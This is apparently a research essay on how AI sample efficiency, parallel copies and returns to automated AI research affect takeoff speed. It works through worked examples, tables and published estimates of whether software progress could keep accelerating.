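A learner that chooses its own experiments can pick the ones that split the remaining explanations most evenly. People do this too, but a machine could compare thousands of possible experiments before each choice.

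Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a chemical among 1,000 possible doses. Each test takes a month and gives a clear answer, and every dose above the lowest harmful one is harmful too. The laboratory needs the fewest tests if it tries the middle dose, discards half of the possibilities, and repeats.

| Plan | Tests | Months |
|---|---|---|
| One test at a time, each chosen using the last result | 10 | 10 |
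| 31 tests at once, then 31 more | 62 | 2 |
| Every dose at once | 999 | 1 |

The method that uses the least data is the slowest. A company with many laboratories would probably run 62 tests to save eight months, and one in a great hurry might run all 999. An AI that learns inefficiently but can run many experiments at once could therefore finish before one that learns perfectly but has to wait for each result, though neither could finish in less than a month.

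### A thousand copies that share what they learn

Pooling the experience of many copies saves time but doesn't reduce the total data. Suppose a person needs 2,000 hours, about a year of work, to learn a job, and each copy of an AI learns ten times less efficiently. The AI then needs

2,000 × 10 = 20,000 hours of experience.

Suppose a machine needs 20,000 hours of experience to learn a job that a person learns in 2,000. A thousand copies can collect that experience in 20 hours each. If they work day and night and combine what they learn, they will know the job in less than a day, 100 times sooner than the person, measured in working hours.

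If an employer needs a thousand trained workers, the same 20,000 hours of practice train all of them. That is 20 hours per worker, a hundredth of what a person needs.

People pool experience too, by teaching and writing, but slowly. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a teacher who talked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would pass on about 9 megabytes each year. Developers can copy a model's parameters, which may take up terabytes, in far less time. Combining what a thousand copies have learned separately is harder. The simplest way is to collect their records and train one model on all the records, which takes more computing power as the number of copies grows.

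The example also assumes that every copy learns something different. If a fraction s of each copy's experience is the same for all of them, the number of hours h that each copy needs is given by

h × (1,000 × (1 − s) + s) = 20,000.

| Experience common to every copy | Hours each copy needs | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 times faster |
| 50% | 40 | 50 times faster |
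| 90% | 198 | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 1,820 | 1.1 times faster |

Overlap could be high in a routine job, where a thousand copies would handle similar invoices. It would also reduce the value of the 300 years of recordings that Forethought imagines, since a thousand people in the same occupation would often record similar work during the same four months. A developer can reduce overlap by giving the copies different customers or asking them to try different methods. Trying different methods works well in programming, where the copies can try almost anything safely, but a hospital can't let a thousand copies experiment on its patients.

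### Noise and slow results

Copies also can't speed up anything that has to happen in sequence. If each of a manager's decisions takes six months to succeed or fail, and the next one depends on the result, ten decisions take five years, however many copies there are. Records of earlier decisions would help if someone had kept them, and so would a simulation if its makers already understood how companies like the manager's develop.

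In fields with very noisy results, people may already be close to the limit. Suppose half of the patients with a disease normally recover, and doctors want to know whether a treatment raises that to 51 per cent. Each patient's result provides only about 0.0003 bits of evidence. Starting from even odds, it takes an average of about

log₂(100) / 0.00029 ≈ 23,000 patients

to reach odds of 100 to 1. An ordinary statistical calculation already uses all the evidence in those results, so a superintelligence given the same list of recoveries could do no better. Treating patients in a thousand hospitals would produce the list sooner without making it any shorter. To need fewer patients, the machine would have to know more about the disease beforehand or measure something more informative than recovery, such as a substance in the blood that shows how the disease is progressing.

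## How the timing of a better learning algorithm changes takeoff speed

An algorithm that learned a job from as little experience as a person needs would affect takeoff differently depending on what AI could already do when it was found. If people find it before AI can do AI research by itself, the discovery could start the takeoff. If automated researchers find it, the takeoff will already have begun inside a few companies, and the algorithm will spread it to the rest of the economy. If nobody finds it for decades, AI may come to match people at most tasks while still learning each new one slowly.

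### If people find it first

In Byrnes's scenario, a small group works out how the brain learns and needs little more research to reach superintelligence. Large companies could also scale up somebody else's idea. The commenter on Knoche's post who expects hardware for quadrillion-parameter models within three to five years sees no prototype that only needs scaling, and so thinks superintelligence might be far off. But the commenter adds that somebody could invent one at any time, and companies could then scale it to the size of the leading models within a year. The commenter cites RLVR as a precedent, because it became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025.

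RLVR was unusually easy to adopt because companies already had pretrained models that sometimes solved the training problems, and they could train those models further on the chips they owned. An addition to language models, such as a way to keep learning on the job, might spread as quickly. An algorithm that replaced pretraining or gradient descent would probably take longer, because engineers would have to write new software and learn how the algorithm behaves in large training runs.

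The later people discover a better learning algorithm, the more chips there will be to run it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 390-fold in five years. A cluster that could run 12,000 copies of a human-level AI at Carlsmith's rate would grow into one that could run 4.7 million. A shortage of electricity or money could slow this growth. Existing AI would also have improved in the meantime, so the new algorithm would have a smaller lead over it.

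Timelines are hard to forecast in this case, because trends in benchmark scores don't show when someone will discover a better learning algorithm. A forecaster who gave the discovery a 3 per cent chance each year would give it a 26 per cent chance within ten years. Takeoff could follow a year or two after the discovery, with little warning.

AI research wouldn't have to be the first job automated, because the new AI could learn anything a person can learn at a computer, including rare and private work for which no developer has training data. Employers' willingness to give it access to the work would matter more than the size of any dataset. Automating physical jobs would still require enough robots, and jobs whose results come slowly would still take longer to learn.

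### Why acceleration depends on r

If people don't find the algorithm, automated researchers may, and how long they take depends on whether their own improvements speed them up. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. The next doubling takes more papers because improvements get harder to find. If it takes three, the two copies finish in a month and a half and progress accelerates, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

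The returns to software research, r, measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. They are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent on it so far. One more doubling of software therefore multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. By then the software does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes

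2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

The table uses invented numbers for illustration. In it, the first doubling takes 4 months, or 6 months if data shortages make every step take 50% longer.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1.2, every step 50% longer | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
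| 1 | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 25.4 |
| Total | About 16 months | About 24 months | About 62 months |

Slowing every doubling by the same factor delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. At r = 1.2, the formula gives unlimited progress after 37 months, or 55 with the slowdown, although physical limits would stop it earlier. At r = 0.6, each doubling takes 59 per cent longer than the last, so there is no explosion. The slowdowns that Forethought expects from data shortages matter much less if they lengthen every doubling by the same factor, as in the middle column, than if they lower r.

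Eth and Davidson's central estimates of r range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources) and 1.4 for image recognition. The image recognition estimate has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

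Eth and Davidson also report 1.6 for reinforcement learning, the only one of these estimates that measures sample efficiency. They give it less weight because their forecast concerns computing power, but it is the most relevant figure for whether researchers can keep making AI learn from less data. Even so, a program that needs half as much practice at Atari isn't necessarily twice as good at research, though the formula assumes it is.

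r can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is near, partly because the largest training runs in 2025 used close to 10²⁶ operations, about 100 times their estimate for a human upbringing. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings. With the illustration's starting speed, that would take 20 months at r = 1.2 and nearly 12 years at r = 0.6. A single breakthrough could also close much of the gap at once, which a formula for steady progress can't represent.

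If people had already found a better learning algorithm, automated researchers would have fewer large gains left to find, but they would learn much more from each experiment.

### When the stock of chips is fixed

The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power kept growing. It would grow slowly in a software intelligence explosion, and that may matter more than any shortage of data. Forethought says algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, because some inventions help much more in larger training runs. That would halve r, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

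Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures for algorithmic progress with and without growth in computing power, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. With the growth that occurred, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had used only 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers, so the rate could be far lower without another invention as important.

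Halving r prevents an explosion if r started below 2, because r then falls below the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would become 0.5 to 2, so r could be on either side of the threshold. In the illustration, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and five doublings would take about five years instead of 16 months.

Eth and Davidson expect researchers to partly work around this limit. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions work best for methods whose behaviour researchers already understand. A small experiment might show no benefit from an invention that would help a lot in a large one. Forethought thinks RLVR is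 probably an example, since a small model rarely succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely if automation comes later. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may open up new groups of useful algorithms, so automated researchers who start with more computing power might find more to improve. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries, which makes an explosion more likely if automation comes early. Both effects could be real, and which is larger depends on whether more computing power opens up new ideas faster than researchers use up the old ones.

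Training time is another limit. If a new model takes three months to train, developers can't keep accelerating progress by producing one every few weeks. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms shorten training too. An algorithm that needed less data would shorten training only if it didn't use much more computation on each example.

Most known ways of saving data use more computation. The record Slowrun entry used roughly 190 times as much as training on more text would have. During an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, that computation would have to come from experiments or from running the automated researchers. Such a method would slow research unless the shortage of data was slowing it even more.

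These methods don't depend on ever larger training runs, however, and seem to work best on small collections of data. They could be useful for teaching a model about a technique that AI has just invented, or about one occupation. Suppose a model with 5 trillion parameters makes 16 passes through 200 million tokens about a job. The training takes

6 × 5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10⁸ × 16 ≈ 10²³ operations.

Doing this for 1,000 occupations would take 10²⁶ operations, or 100 days on the cluster that could run 12,000 copies of a human-level AI. A company could spare the cluster after an intelligence explosion, but during one it would lose 100 days of AI research. Byrnes expects his algorithm to need less computation as well as less data, which would avoid this tradeoff.

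### Progress on what is easy to check

Automated researchers may improve some parts of AI much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with two processes that are both necessary for training and whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1, and AI can improve only A₂. A tenfold improvement raises A to 1.8, and even an unlimited improvement raises it only to 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process.

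They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running a trained model more efficiently, and less in designing new models. Some of the easy improvements, such as keeping chips busy more of the time, also offer only limited gains. Automated researchers could therefore make much of the available engineering progress before finding a better learning algorithm.

Sample efficiency is easy to test at small scale, though. The first Slowrun entry trained in 47 minutes for about $12, so 10,000 similar experiments would cost about $120,000. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model, or helps with a real job, would cost much more.

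Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI research can accelerate through narrow capabilities alone. AI might then solve old mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remained slow. They suggest that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores could discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps updating its parameters while in use, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress.

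That discovery would change which jobs AI takes over. Before it, automated researchers would be best at programming, mathematics and AI research, where they can test answers quickly. Afterwards, AI could learn most other computer-based jobs, and Forethought expects it to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. The timing for those jobs would depend more on when AI research becomes automated and whether r stays above 1 than on how much data each industry has collected.

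### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, estimated whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies added no people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. For the AI gain they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in their units. The research gain per point must therefore exceed

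1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 per cent. As an example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

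ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, while a self-sustaining acceleration requires it to become twice as productive.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the effect, and labour is only one part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. The staff survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the score came from a different model.

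But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI didn't help the staff during the first seven points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine, the recent return would be just above 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. However, if fixed computing power halved the return to research, the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent.

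In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The companies' other measurements show rapid adoption, but they don't measure this loop directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, so a test of research decisions is more relevant. Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models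 released in 2025.

We can also estimate the research gain from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain would reach the threshold only if running AI took up about half of all research spending.

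OpenAI doesn't publish that share, but it reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a newer OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

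At $600 a day, a researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. That would be at least half of research spending only if her pay and her share of all experiments together cost no more than another $150,000. This seems unlikely, since experiments accounted for about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But the comparison would change greatly if spending quadrupled again.

### If nobody finds it for a long time

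AI could still become very capable without learning efficiently. The commenter who compared a future breakthrough to RLVR expects scale alone to produce AGI, somewhere between ten trillion and a quadrillion parameters. RLVR would let these models acquire useful skills despite their inefficiency. But the commenter calls the result a "hobbled kind of AGI" that would learn deep skills too slowly to lead quickly to superintelligence.

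Scale alone may be harder to achieve than this suggests. A quadrillion-parameter model would need 20 quadrillion tokens under the Chinchilla law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is 500 times the size of the largest open corpus Knoche lists. A developer could use less text or repeat it, but the model would then gain less from its size. The developer could also have AI write more text, but the model would then depend on the quality of that text.

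In this case, the pace of progress would depend heavily on money and chips. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for larger data centres, more experts and more practice environments, and these make the next generation of AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model and expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Companies need time to build power stations and factories, and experts need time to demonstrate their work.

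Progress could be fast even if it didn't keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI software would become about 30 times more productive in a little under a year. Progress would be much slower in the following years. An AI that learns slowly might therefore cause a year of upheaval in AI research without producing superintelligence.

The date of AGI would depend on the definition. A forecaster who counts any AI that can do most jobs might expect it within a few years. Bouchard, who requires AGI to learn quickly from little data, wouldn't count such a system. Superintelligence in every field would probably come later than in either of the other cases, because each field would need its own large supply of examples.

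Developers would first automate programming and then routine office work, where many people do similar, well-recorded tasks. People would keep the rare, private and fast-changing parts of their jobs for longer.

### Sample efficiency in takeoff forecasts

Forecasts of takeoff can leave out the difference between a fast learner and many copies of a slow one. Eth and Davidson measure software by how much AI research it can do. Their model counts better sample efficiency if it increases that output, but has no separate variable for it. They note that needing less data usually reduces training computation too. That isn't true of the methods that make hundreds of passes through the same text.

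Cunningham and colleagues include data as an input to AI capabilities but define algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. They discuss sample-efficient algorithms only in words, as something a narrow AI might discover. Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a sign that data won't hold AI back. But that finding relies on an unreliable split between data and parameters.

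Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks bases its forecast mainly on sample efficiency, but its estimates of the delays are judgements, not results from a growth model. Byrnes likewise bases his forecast on a better learning algorithm without modelling how quickly researchers improve it.

The surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite don't cover when a better learning algorithm will arrive. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Either event could happen even if AI systems still needed thousands of examples to learn a new job.

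To separate the two kinds of progress, a model would need one variable for how much research AI can do and another for how many real examples AI needs to learn something new. Suppose a new method let AI learn nursing from a hundredth of the examples without making it a better AI researcher. The conditions for acceleration used by Eth and Davidson and by Cunningham and colleagues wouldn't change, but hospitals could start using the AI much sooner.
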